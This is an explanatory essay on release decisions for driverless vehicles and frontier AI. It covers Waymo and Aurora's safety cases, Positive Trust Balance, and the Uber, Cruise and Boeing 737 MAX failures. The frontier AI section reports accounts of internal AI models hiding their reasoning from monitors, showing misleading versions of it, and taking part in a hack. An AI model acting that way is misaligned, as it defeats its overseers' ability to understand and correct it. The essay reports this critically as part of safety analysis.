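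The Safety Board can refuse a release, and under Waymo's 2020 procedures the company delays a new step until engineers have addressed the critical issues. The owner of a method has no formal veto. Waymo cannot yet combine all the risks into one number, so it judges the twelve results together and gives no criterion priority. In principle, a release that did poorly around cyclists could pass if its other results were strong, whereas it would fail under Koopman's separate thresholds. Favarò and colleagues add that a single event can still block a release and has done so.

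A separate team writes Waymo's safety case, which examines whether the review is sound. The team's leaders are safety specialists who did not develop the methods, and another reviewer checks their work for bias. All of these people work for Waymo. The company has not published the full set of targets, so outsiders can learn the order of the steps but not how hard the tests are to pass. Favarò and colleagues want industry and regulators to agree on minimum benchmarks, but only after settling which measurements to use.

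### Aurora's safety case

Aurora breaks its safety case down into claims. According to Aurora's *Getting Ready for Driverless Operations*, staff define what evidence would satisfy each claim, and teams across the company then collect it. Safety Case Leads assess the evidence and can demand more before they close a claim. Aurora promised not to run trucks without a driver until it had closed the whole case.

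By the end of October 2024, Aurora estimated that it had finished 97 per cent of the safety argument for its truck. This figure did not measure how safe the truck was, and the remaining 3 per cent could have included the hardest claims.

A closed case can also contain known weaknesses. Under the procedure in Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025), if the truck fails to meet a safety requirement in testing, the company can fix the problem, reduce the risk or accept it. Some residual risk is unavoidable, but someone who hears only that the case is closed cannot tell how many risks the company accepted or how serious they were.

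The Safety Review Board accepts those risks and makes the launch decision, and the chief executive is ultimately accountable for safety. The board's members run departments such as software, hardware and operations, so the head of software helps decide whether the software is ready. That person understands the evidence well but may also have promised to finish on time. The release process also covers business and legal considerations, but Aurora does not explain what happens when these conflict with the safety evidence.

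Aurora launched its driverless trucking service in April 2025. The next month its truck supplier, Paccar, in effect vetoed part of the release by asking for an observer in the driver's seat. Aurora agreed, although it said that safety did not require one.

### Safety management systems

A release board can only weigh risks that someone has reported to it. A safety management system is the set of standing procedures an organisation uses to find, report, decide on and correct such risks. Airlines and nuclear plants have long used such systems, and Aurora adapted its own from aviation.

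Aurora's employees, contractors and suppliers can all file safety concerns. A safety team then looks for the cause and assigns someone to correct it. The company promises not to punish people for filing reports, and employees can ask it to ground the fleet if they see an unreasonable risk. Motional's staff can raise concerns anonymously through a "Red Button" (Motional's *Voluntary Safety Self Assessment 2026* (2026)).

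Aurora also tracks measurements that might reveal a problem before anyone is hurt, such as how often its trucks brake hard. A single hard stop may be the right response to a surprise, but engineers investigate if hard braking becomes more frequent than usual.

With such a system, the doubt of the engineer with 300 wet-night crossings should reach the board even if the engineer's manager dislikes it. The best sign that the system works would be that the company delayed a launch because of a junior employee's report.

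### Limiting the scale of a release

Both companies' boards can approve a limited release. Waymo's board can exclude difficult conditions such as dense fog, introduce the software to the fleet in stages, cap the total mileage, and set each city's share of it. Aurora first reduced the number of people in each truck from two to one. It planned to run an empty truck without a driver next, then carry customers' freight with a single truck before adding more.

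Releasing software to a few cars first reveals common faults quickly but can miss rare ones. Waymo's fleet was driving more than 4 million miles a week in March 2026, according to the company's *From the road* (2026). In a hypothetical release, 5 per cent of the cars run new software for a week and drive 200,000 miles with it. A fault that occurs once in 50,000 miles has a 98 per cent chance of appearing in that week. A fault that occurs once in 10 million miles has only a 2 per cent chance, but it would appear about every two and a half weeks on average once the whole fleet had the software.

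A mileage cap limits the harm from rare faults, even though driving so few miles is unlikely to reveal them. Miles are also a poor measure of experience with unusual situations, because a car can drive a long way on freeways without encountering a lane that workers have closed.

### Two halts on the freeway

Waymo has had to stop its freeway service twice in 2026. By June, its cars had entered closed freeway construction zones more than a dozen times. The company paused freeway rides and recalled nearly 4,000 cars for a software update (Miller, 2026, *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*).

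After freeway service resumed, three more Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and another incident involved highway patrol vehicles on Interstate 280, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways. The DMV called the repeated entries "an imminent hazard to public safety" and said they had continued despite an earlier restriction and fix. The order covered only California, but Waymo paused freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them. By the end of the month, Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its cars because they could enter closed freeway lanes and did not stay stopped when police used hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

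Waymo's decision to stop everywhere was more cautious than the law required. But the company had put cars back on freeways after a fix that did not solve the problem, and the DMV had to intervene. Waymo's procedures allow it to suspend all or part of the service when monitoring reveals a new risk. These procedures would be more convincing if, before resuming, the company had announced what would make it stop again, such as one more car entering a work zone with people in it.

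Waymo's injury statistics would have been a poor measure of this danger. A car can drive past road workers many times before it hits one, so a company that waits for injuries will act too late.

### Positive Trust Balance

Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, proposed a way to decide on a release when the evidence is bound to be incomplete. They start from the problem that a company can become confident that its car is safe only by putting it on the road in large numbers, but needs that confidence to justify doing so.

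One approach separates the expected level of safety from the uncertainty around it. At launch, the company must have good evidence that the car's expected risk is acceptable, for example because it is no higher than a human driver's. The company doesn't have to rule out that the car is worse, provided it commits to finding out quickly and fixing whatever is wrong.

Suppose human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles. A developer is 90 per cent confident that its car causes 0.5, but sees a 10 per cent chance that it causes 3. The expected rate is

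0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.75,

which is better than the human rate. The company could release the car under Positive Trust Balance if it met the other conditions, despite a one in ten chance that the car is three times as deadly as a human driver. If the developer were only 70 per cent confident, the expected rate would be 1.25 and the company would have to wait. (These figures are invented, and Koopman and Wagner do not specify how a developer should arrive at them.)

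The company first has to do as much analysis, simulation and testing as is reasonably practicable. Koopman and Wagner imagine a developer that simulates 10 billion miles, based on 100 million miles of recorded driving, and checks the simulator against 10 million miles of road tests. Even this would miss many rare events. If there were 1,000 kinds of dangerous event and each happened on average once in 100 million miles, about 370 kinds would be missing from the recordings, and the fleet would meet one of those roughly every 270,000 miles on the road.

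The company must also follow sound engineering practice, because tests alone will not find every fault. Its ordinary software should meet established safety standards, and its developers should avoid known mistakes in machine learning, such as training the system on the data they will later use to test it. This mistake can make the system appear to perform better than it would on new data.

Feedback after release is meant to reduce the remaining uncertainty. Carmakers have traditionally waited for a clear pattern of accidents before recalling a car, but Koopman and Wagner want the company to investigate every incident, including near misses. Suppose the good car in the example has a near miss every 10,000 miles and the bad one has six times as many. After 100,000 miles, the good car will have had about 10 near misses and the bad one about 60. Over that distance, the bad car would kill an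 average of 0.003 people. If near misses are a reliable sign of fatal crashes, the company could tell the two cars apart long before the first death.

A sound release decision depends on a strong safety culture, because nobody outside a company can force it to search thoroughly for safety problems in its own product. Staff have to report problems, and managers have to act on them even when that means stopping a profitable service.

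### What the proposal would forbid

Under Positive Trust Balance, a company may not release a car that it expects to be more dangerous than a human driver in the hope that the car will improve with experience. This is stricter than the utilitarian case for early release. The company also may not leave a car on the road once it suspects the car is unacceptably dangerous, while waiting for enough fatal crashes to prove it.

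Koopman and Wagner argue that planning to fix bugs with updates doesn't justify lower standards for the first version. They also argue that a developer has no excuse for neglecting the established standards for ordinary software, even though nobody has settled the best methods for machine learning.

The proposal is far less clear about how much testing is enough. "Reasonably practicable" depends partly on cost, so a company short of money could claim to have done all it could after much less testing than a rich one. Koopman and Wagner give no minimum mileage and no limit on the acceptable probability that the car will turn out worse than expected, so in most cases the company will have to make those judgements.

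They also suggest that, in the end, it matters most whether people trust self-driving cars as much as human-driven ones. This is an odd test of safety, since good advertising can raise trust. Koopman himself warned a year later, in his discussion with Kuipers, Widen and Wolf, that an hour in a seemingly safe car can make people complacent.

### Satisfying it on paper

A company could produce documents for every part of Positive Trust Balance without making its cars much safer. For each part, some kinds of evidence are harder to fake than others.

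| Part | Easy to produce | Harder to fake |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | A very large number of simulated miles | Good results in situations that an outsider chose and the developers had not seen |
| Engineering practice | A list of standards the company follows | Records of failed checks and the design changes that followed |
| Feedback | A dashboard of safety measurements | Limits set before launch, and a halt when the cars exceeded one |
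| Safety culture | A policy against retaliation | A launch delayed because of a junior employee's report |

Waymo (2025) announced in November that the testing company TÜV SÜD had audited its safety case programme. The auditors read Waymo's policies, interviewed staff and checked that they applied the policies consistently. They concluded that the programme followed an industry consortium's guidance and met an international standard. The audit is useful evidence that Waymo does what it claims to do, but it doesn't show that the resulting decisions are right. The following May, Waymo's cars were driving into freeway work zones.

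### Aurora's stock-market filing

The law professor William Widen thought investors and the public should know what standard a company will apply before it removes the driver. In the discussion with Koopman and colleagues, he criticised the document that Aurora filed with US regulators in 2021, when preparing to list on the stock market. He could not tell from the filing whether Aurora would wait until it was highly confident that its system was safer than a human driver, or would release a more dangerous system and hope to improve it. He compared the second policy to using people on the highway as guinea pigs.

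Aurora promised in the filing to "do the right thing" and to be reasonable. But Widen noted that Aurora defined good judgement as acting in the best interest of the company and its partners, which is roughly what the law already expects of any company's directors. He also objected to its reasoning that computers would reduce crashes because they don't get drunk or tired. That holds only if they don't make too many mistakes of their own, and in his view no company yet had good grounds to claim this.

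Aurora has disclosed much more since then. In August 2021 it published the top four levels of its safety case (Autonomous Vehicle International). By 2025 it had explained how it closes claims, who makes the launch decision and how it would expand. In June 2026 it announced that an outside firm, Edge Case, had reviewed the evidence behind the safety case. Koopman and Wagner worked for Edge Case when they proposed Positive Trust Balance, so the reviewers probably knew what to look for.

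Widen's original question still lacks a clear answer. In the 2025 report, Aurora promises to establish "an acceptable level of performance" before any launch, but its account of the decision gives no figure and no comparison with human drivers. In simulations of fatal crashes on Interstate 45 in Texas, Aurora's software took the place of the driver who had started each crash and avoided them all. This result is encouraging, but like Waymo's simulations of fatal crashes in Arizona, it doesn't show how often the software makes mistakes that people wouldn't, which is the number Widen asked for.

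### Investors, rivals and the cost of claims

Widen warned that people at these companies face a moral hazard, meaning they may take more risk because others will bear the harm. A company running out of money has a strong incentive to believe its car is ready. He suspected that an individual engineer could have only a limited effect on this by blowing the whistle.

A public launch date adds to the pressure, because whoever assesses the last few claims in the safety case will know what the company has promised. In late 2024, with part of its safety case still unfinished, Aurora told investors and customers that it would launch in April 2025. It had already moved the date back from the end of 2024, which suggests that it could resist the pressure at least once. The announcement doesn't mean that the evidence was weak when April came.

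A company that spends another six months on tests may lose customers to a rival that launches now. The company that waits bears the whole cost of the delay, while much of the benefit goes to pedestrians who will never pay for a ride. Koopman would like the industry to treat safety as aviation does, with every company meeting the same standard and competing on other things. Companies have some selfish reason to agree, because a crash by a careless rival could turn the public against all of them.

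A company can also go wrong by measuring the harm from a fault only by the legal claims it expects to pay. Suppose a fault will probably kill three people over the life of a fleet, each death will cost $8 million to settle, and a repair costs $30 million. The claims come to $24 million, so a company that counts nothing else will not repair the fault. The US Department of Transportation values preventing a death at more than $13 million in its cost-benefit calculations. At that value, preventing the three deaths is worth more than $39 million, which justifies the repair.

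Koopman argues that companies often get even the selfish calculation wrong, because they underestimate how often a fault will cause harm and how much a few widely reported deaths will damage their reputation. If the fault in the example kills six people instead of three, the claims alone cost $48 million, and the repair would have saved money. The popular account of the Pinto became the best-known example of this kind of calculation. Kuipers, the computer scientist in the same discussion, suspected that managers leave out public trust because it is hard to price.

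### Whether the remedies work

The usual remedies are to set the release criteria in advance, bring in independent reviewers, let safety staff report directly to top management, and publish the results. Driverless vehicles provide little direct evidence that any of these work, so most of the evidence has to come from other fields.

Medicine provides the best evidence for fixing criteria in advance. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined large American trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease. Among those published before 2000, 17 of 30 found a significant benefit. By 2000, researchers had to register beforehand which outcome they would measure, and only 2 of the 25 later trials found one. Other things may have changed too, but the drop from 57 to 8 per cent suggests researchers had often been choosing the outcome that made a treatment look good. A release board with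 twelve criteria and unpublished targets could likewise choose the criteria and targets that make its system look safe.

Waymo already sets its targets before each evaluation, and Koopman (2024), in *Beyond Net Risk for Autonomous Vehicles*, recommends that companies also state them publicly. If a company fears that rivals would learn too much, it could instead give the targets to a regulator before the tests begin. The regulator could later check that they had not been changed.

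It matters a great deal who chooses and pays an independent reviewer. Esther Duflo and three colleagues tested this with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which normally hired their own pollution auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. Aurora commissioned its own 2024 audit by TÜV SÜD, as companies usually do. Nothing suggests that those auditors were dishonest, but an auditor chosen by the regulator would be easier to believe.

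The case for a separate chain of command rests more on experience of disasters than on measured results. After the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, investigators recommended that NASA set up an engineering authority independent of the managers responsible for schedules and budgets. NASA adopted a version of this, and the remaining 22 shuttle flights all returned safely. But NASA had lost two shuttles in its first 113 flights, and even at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights was about 67 per cent. Aurora's auditors praised the independence of its safety organisation, although a board that includes the department heads makes the final decision.

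The evidence for safety management systems as a whole is somewhat better. In a 2012 review for the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, Matthew Thomas found that transport organisations with a certified system had lower accident rates. The studies he reviewed gave conflicting results about which parts of the system helped, and careful organisations may simply be more likely to seek certification.

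Publication lets outsiders check a company's claims, as the IIHS did with Waymo's crash rate. It is harder to tell whether publication makes cars safer, because the companies with the best records have the most reason to publish.

### Frontier AI developers

Companies that build the most capable AI models face a similar decision. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI set capability thresholds, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, and required adequate safeguards before the release of any model that reaches one. The company also reserved the right to relax these requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Outside groups such as METR and Britain's AI Security Institute test some models, generally with the developer's cooperation. They can report what they find but can't stop a release, whereas the DMV was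 able to stop Waymo's freeway service.

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, a November Axios article, Mills (2026) reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. She spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, who told her that these models were difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff also feared that executives would put profit first. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. The sources are anonymous, and their doubts do not prove that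 the models are unsafe. But Positive Trust Balance requires a reasonable expectation of safety at launch, and a company whose own experts widely lack that expectation should not release the model.

The comparison with vehicles holds for the incentives, the circular problem of evidence and the value of starting small. It is weaker for the tests. Being on a test track doesn't make a robotaxi drive more carefully, but Mills's sources described models that hide their reasoning from the people monitoring them or show them a misleading version of it. There is also no equivalent of a speed limit or mapped district to confine a general-purpose model, or of the human crash rate to compare it with. Most importantly, an AI model can do harm before its release, unlike a car that stays in the garage. Mills reports that unreleased models were responsible for the Hugging Face hack, and Anthropic said in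 its reply that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". An AI company therefore needs to apply its criteria before it trains a model or lets its own staff use it, when it has even less evidence than a carmaker has at launch.

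## Three failed decisions: Uber, Cruise and Boeing

In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. In 2023 a Cruise robotaxi dragged a woman along a street in San Francisco. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators later obtained internal messages and data from these companies, so outsiders can compare what people there knew with what they decided.

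Only the Cruise car was fully autonomous. Uber's car had a backup driver, and the 737 MAX had a crew as well as automation. The 737 MAX is still a useful comparison because Boeing, like Uber, relied on the people on board to catch the automation's errors.

### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's driving software hit Elaine Herzberg at 39 mph as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, reconstructs the crash second by second. The car's sensors detected her from about 350 feet away, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

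| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
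| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Each time the software reclassified the object, it discarded the object's earlier positions, and with them the evidence that something was moving steadily across the road. It could predict that a person would cross outside a crosswalk, but only from the movements of an object it had consistently classified as a pedestrian.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, so that false alarms would not make the car brake violently. The backup driver was supposed to take over during that second, but the car gave her no alert. After the second passed, the software could no longer avoid the crash within its braking limit. Uber had designed it not to brake hard just to soften an impact, so it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently.

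Based on its recorded speeds, the car was about 73 feet from Herzberg when the emergency began. To stop in that distance, it had to decelerate at about 0.85 g. The tyres could deliver 0.92 g on that road, but Uber had limited the software to 0.71 g. If the car had started braking at 0.92 g a fifth of a second into the emergency, it would have hit her at roughly 14 mph. A 2011 study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety estimated a pedestrian's average risk of death at 10 per cent in an impact at 23 mph and 50 per cent at 42 mph, so slowing the car before impact could well have saved her.

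The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. Uber solved both the radar and the braking problems within nine months of the crash.

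That left the backup driver, who was streaming a television show on her phone and had spent about a third of the drive looking down. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start reacting. Until the previous autumn, Uber had put two people in each car. It dropped the second so that it could run more cars, while other companies, such as Cruise, used two (Fortune, 2019).

Uber had good reason to expect that its backup drivers would stop paying attention. In the ten months to February 2018, it caught 18 of them breaking its ban on phones and dismissed nine. Cameras recorded the drivers, but Uber seldom checked the footage unless someone reported a problem. The NTSB cites research showing that people monitor automation less well when it rarely fails, so a backup driver may become less reliable as the software improves.

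Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's testing operation, warned senior colleagues by email that a car had been damaged nearly every other day in February and that some drivers lacked proper training, according to The Information, which published the email that December. He wanted far fewer cars on the road and a second person back in each one. Uber recorded only 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode over a year and a half, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car. Miller was probably also counting minor damage and incidents during manual driving. But he was right about the drivers, and his proposal would have put a second person in the car that killed Herzberg.

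Uber's self-driving unit employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division, formal safety plan or safety management system. Its head of operations also served as safety manager, despite having no background in safety. Uber had a technical or practical reason for each safeguard it weakened, but nobody had the job of asking what would protect a pedestrian if the driver looked away.

The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause of the Uber crash and the company's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. It also criticised Arizona, which let companies test cars without applying for permission if a person was on board. Uber could have prevented the crash more easily than anyone else, through its engineers or its managers. An industry committee had published guidelines on training and supervising test drivers in 2015, but they were voluntary.

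Uber settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks. A county prosecutor found no basis in 2019 for charging the company, although the state later prosecuted the driver. Uber sold its self-driving unit to Aurora in December 2020.

### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a woman entered a crosswalk in central San Francisco against the signal. A human-driven Nissan hit her, threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane and drove off. The Cruise car, which had nobody inside, braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at roughly 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

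According to Cruise, the software had classified the collision as a side impact. Pulling out of traffic is often sensible after a side impact, but it is dangerous when a person is under the car. The software could have kept driving for up to 100 feet, or a block, while looking for a place to stop. It stopped sooner because it detected something interfering with a wheel.

Koopman and Widen criticise Cruise for trying to portray the dragging as a freak event nobody could have foreseen. The first collision was unusual, but a car that has just hit someone should not move again until it has located that person, whatever caused the collision. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, concluded that an attentive human driver would have realised the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

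Cruise also had remote staff, but Fortune (2024) reports that the company's internal investigation could not establish exactly what they saw. One later recalled seeing the woman thrown onto the car and hearing bumps. Another said the car was already pulling over.

Most of the case concerns what Cruise did over the following days. The company's outside lawyers, Quinn Emanuel, read more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former staff and contractors, but no regulators. Cruise filed the lawyers' report with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates ride services in the state (Cruise, 2024).

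At 3:45 a.m. on 3 October, an engineering director told colleagues in a chat channel that the car had apparently moved with the woman under it. More than 100 employees knew this before the first meetings with officials that day. As staff prepared to brief the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, a senior lawyer called the movement the "biggest issue candidly". They prepared an answer in case somebody asked about it, but otherwise planned to play a 45-second video without explaining it.

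| Audience | What Cruise provided on 3 October | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | A video that cut out before the dragging, then the full video that afternoon | Two written reports left out the dragging. The third, on 3 November, included it |
| California's DMV | The full video, according to most Cruise staff. The DMV says the footage ended when the car first stopped | Cruise uploaded the full video on 13 October |
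| CPUC | A phone call that did not mention the dragging | Cruise sent the full video on 19 October |
| City transport, police and fire officials | The full video, several times | They noticed the movement and Cruise answered their questions |
| Journalists | A shorter video and a statement that the car had stopped immediately | Forbes reported the dragging on 6 October |

Cruise's staff were preoccupied with early news stories that blamed their car for the whole accident and left out the Nissan. Correcting those stories was reasonable, but the company kept telling journalists that the car had stopped immediately, even well after its communications team knew this was false.

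The first written report to NHTSA came from a paralegal who said he had not heard about the dragging. His draft went to lawyers who knew about it, but none of them added it to the report. A week later he asked colleagues for updates, misread a reply about the woman's medical condition, and told NHTSA there was nothing new.

The day after the accident, safety and engineering staff also asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided against it because of the cars' overall record. Vogt reportedly called the accident an "edge case". Cruise's cars had driven just over five million miles by then, a distance over which human drivers would cause about 0.06 deaths at the national rate. Even if the cars had been preventing all such deaths, pausing them for a few weeks would have reduced safety by almost nothing.

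In August, the DMV had made Cruise halve its fleet after a collision with a fire engine. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise then took two steps that its leaders could have taken three weeks earlier: it stopped driverless service everywhere and recalled 950 cars for a software update that would have kept the car in San Francisco stationary.

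The lawyers blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. They did not find that anyone had set out to deceive, largely because Cruise had given the full video to NHTSA within hours and shown it to city officials. However, one employee had heard that a colleague left the DMV meeting saying they had "dodged a bullet". In November 2024, ten months after the lawyers finished, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation.

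Cruise paid a $500,000 criminal fine under that agreement, which let it avoid prosecution if it met certain conditions. It paid another $1.5 million to NHTSA over its incomplete reports. Fortune (2024) reported that the CPUC could also fine Cruise $1.5 million and that Cruise had offered $75,000. It eventually paid $112,500. Vogt resigned in November 2023, and the company cut about a quarter of its staff the next month.

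These fines totalled about $2.1 million, which was trivial for a company of this size, and losing the permit mattered far more. In December 2024 Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business after spending more than $10 billion on it. GM cited cost and growing competition, so the accident may not have been decisive, but Cruise had lost a year in which Waymo expanded.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

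Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s had and mounted them further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. To counteract this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. MCAS acted when the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted and a sensor showed that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air.

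The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor gave a wrong reading, MCAS would push the nose down when it shouldn't. The pilots could reverse this with a switch on the control column, but MCAS would start again about five seconds after they released the switch. They could stop it for good only by cutting the electrical power to the tail's motor.

Boeing first designed MCAS to move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees, and only when a second type of sensor also detected a sharp manoeuvre. In 2016, after test flights revealed handling problems at low speed, it raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and removed the requirement for the second type of sensor.

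An aircraft is not allowed to have a single part whose failure could destroy it. Boeing rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as much less serious than the loss of an aircraft, because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond correctly within about four seconds. Its whole case for using one sensor therefore depended on an estimate of how quickly pilots would react.

Boeing had evidence against the estimate. A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, and had called the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, about this result. The NTSB also examined the estimate and found that Boeing's simulator tests had moved the tail without reproducing the faulty sensor. In the accidents,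 the sensor fault also set off several other warnings at once, which the pilots had to make sense of.

At least one engineer identified the weakness, asking colleagues by email in December 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Boeing kept the design. The following November, its chief technical pilot discovered in a simulator that MCAS now operated at low speed. He had earlier persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and he told a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to regulators. He did not correct the mistake, and two months later he reminded the FAA to keep MCAS out of the manual.

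Boeing had promised airlines that pilots of older 737s could fly the MAX without simulator training, and it had agreed to give Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training. Describing a powerful new system in the manual would have made the FAA more likely to require it.

The FAA delegates much of its certification work to manufacturers' employees, who act on the FAA's behalf while the manufacturer pays them. It had delegated the review of MCAS's safety assessment to Boeing. An international panel of regulators concluded in 2019 that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to judge it properly. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39 per cent of the employees with these delegated powers said they had perceived undue pressure. Delegation gives regulators expertise they lack, but an employee needs considerable courage to delay an aircraft the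 company is waiting to sell.

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the sea off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. A badly calibrated sensor had triggered MCAS, and the captain countered it more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer. Indonesian investigators identified nine contributing factors, including the design of MCAS, its absence from the manual, poor maintenance and the crew's handling of the emergency.

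Boeing and the FAA then told pilots how to respond if the tail moved by itself, and Boeing began to rewrite the software. In December the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, or one every two or three years, but it let the aircraft keep flying. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. Its pilots had cut the power to the tail's motor, as the instructions advised, but could not turn the tail by hand at that speed. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

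Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft, and the FAA kept it grounded for 20 months. The revised MCAS compares the readings from both sensors and activates only once per event, and pilots now train for it in a simulator. Boeing's engineers could have made these changes before the first flight. The FAA could also have stopped the release, or grounded the fleet after the first crash.

In January 2021 federal prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States by deceiving the FAA about MCAS. They agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing improved its compliance and paid $2.5 billion. Of this, $1.77 billion was compensation for airlines, $500 million was for the victims' families, and only $243.6 million was a criminal penalty. In 2022 Boeing paid another $200 million to settle charges that it had misled investors.

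The Justice Department decided in 2024 that Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the terms. Under a new deal in 2025, Boeing committed a further $1.1 billion to fines, compensation and safety improvements, and avoided a conviction. The judge dismissed the case that November, although he disagreed that this served the public interest. Some families challenged the dismissal in an appeals court. Prosecutors charged only one person over the crashes, the technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

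### Ignorance, inaction and silence

Uber, Cruise and Boeing could each have discovered most of what they missed with equipment they already had. Uber's engineers may not have realised how their software would handle a person pushing a bicycle. The company used motorised dummies on a closed course to teach its drivers to look out for jaywalkers, but its software did not account for jaywalking. Cruise does not seem to have known that its software could misclassify a person under the car as a side impact. Boeing had never tested pilots under the full confusion that a faulty sensor would cause.

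People with the power to act knew about other dangers and left them in place. Uber knew that drivers used their phones, Cruise's leaders kept the fleet running after they knew that the car had dragged someone, and Boeing knew that a test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to respond. More test miles would have done little about these dangers, since Uber's fleet had already driven the route in Tempe about 50,000 times.

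Boeing and Cruise also failed to tell their regulators what they knew, which kept people outside the companies from correcting their mistakes. There is no record of a comparable failure at Uber, but the state required almost no information from it. Cruise staff told one another about the dragging within hours but assumed that everyone else would learn of it from a video. At Boeing, different parts of the company each knew some of the facts, and few people had reason to put them together.

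The penalties corresponded more closely to deception than to harm. Prosecutors charged Boeing with deceiving a regulator, and Cruise admitted to filing a false report. Uber's car killed someone, but the company had told no such lie and faced no criminal charge. Punishing deception gives companies a good reason to disclose what they know, but much less reason to run tests that might reveal problems. A manager who fears prosecution may prefer not to run them.

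Companies can also lose the freedom to check their own work. Koopman and colleagues discussed this risk for carmakers, which certify their own vehicles in the US. Boeing lost some of that freedom in 2019, when the FAA took back the job of issuing safety certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft. The following year, Congress tightened the rules on delegating certification work to manufacturers.

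### How far three disasters can be trusted as evidence

People study these cases because they ended badly, which makes them a poor guide to how often a given weakness leads to disaster. Suppose nine in ten companies that have a disaster had ignored an internal warning, but so had six in ten companies that never have a disaster. If we had put a company's chance of disaster at 1 per cent, learning that it had ignored a warning would raise our estimate to only about 1.5 per cent. Nobody knows the real figures, because no one publishes the warnings that weren't followed by a disaster.

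Hindsight also makes the evidence look clearer than it was. Miller's colleagues probably received other alarming messages the month he sent his email, so it may not have seemed as prophetic then as it does now. The NTSB's investigators judged Uber's safety culture knowing that somebody had died, and they might have judged it less harshly after a year without a serious crash.

Three cases are enough to refute a general claim, however. They show that having a person on board may not make a system safe if the company supports that person poorly, and that a company cannot assume its regulator will learn of a problem just because a hundred employees know about it.

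Some of the evidence comes from comparisons within a case, which are less vulnerable to this kind of selection. Volvo's simulations changed only the emergency braking, and the outcome changed in 17 cases out of 20. A similar comparison happened by chance in Indonesia, where a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor on the evening before Flight 610. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit helped them work out what was wrong, and they cut the power to the tail's motor and landed safely. This fits with Miller's request for a second person in Uber's cars, though it doesn't measure the value of an extra person.

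Near misses like that flight would make a fairer sample than disasters if people reported them fully. The crew that landed safely recorded some of the warnings in the aircraft's log but left out the continuous stall warning and the procedure they had used to stop the tail from moving. The crew that took off the next morning had no way of knowing about either.

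## Building social norms into the system's behaviour

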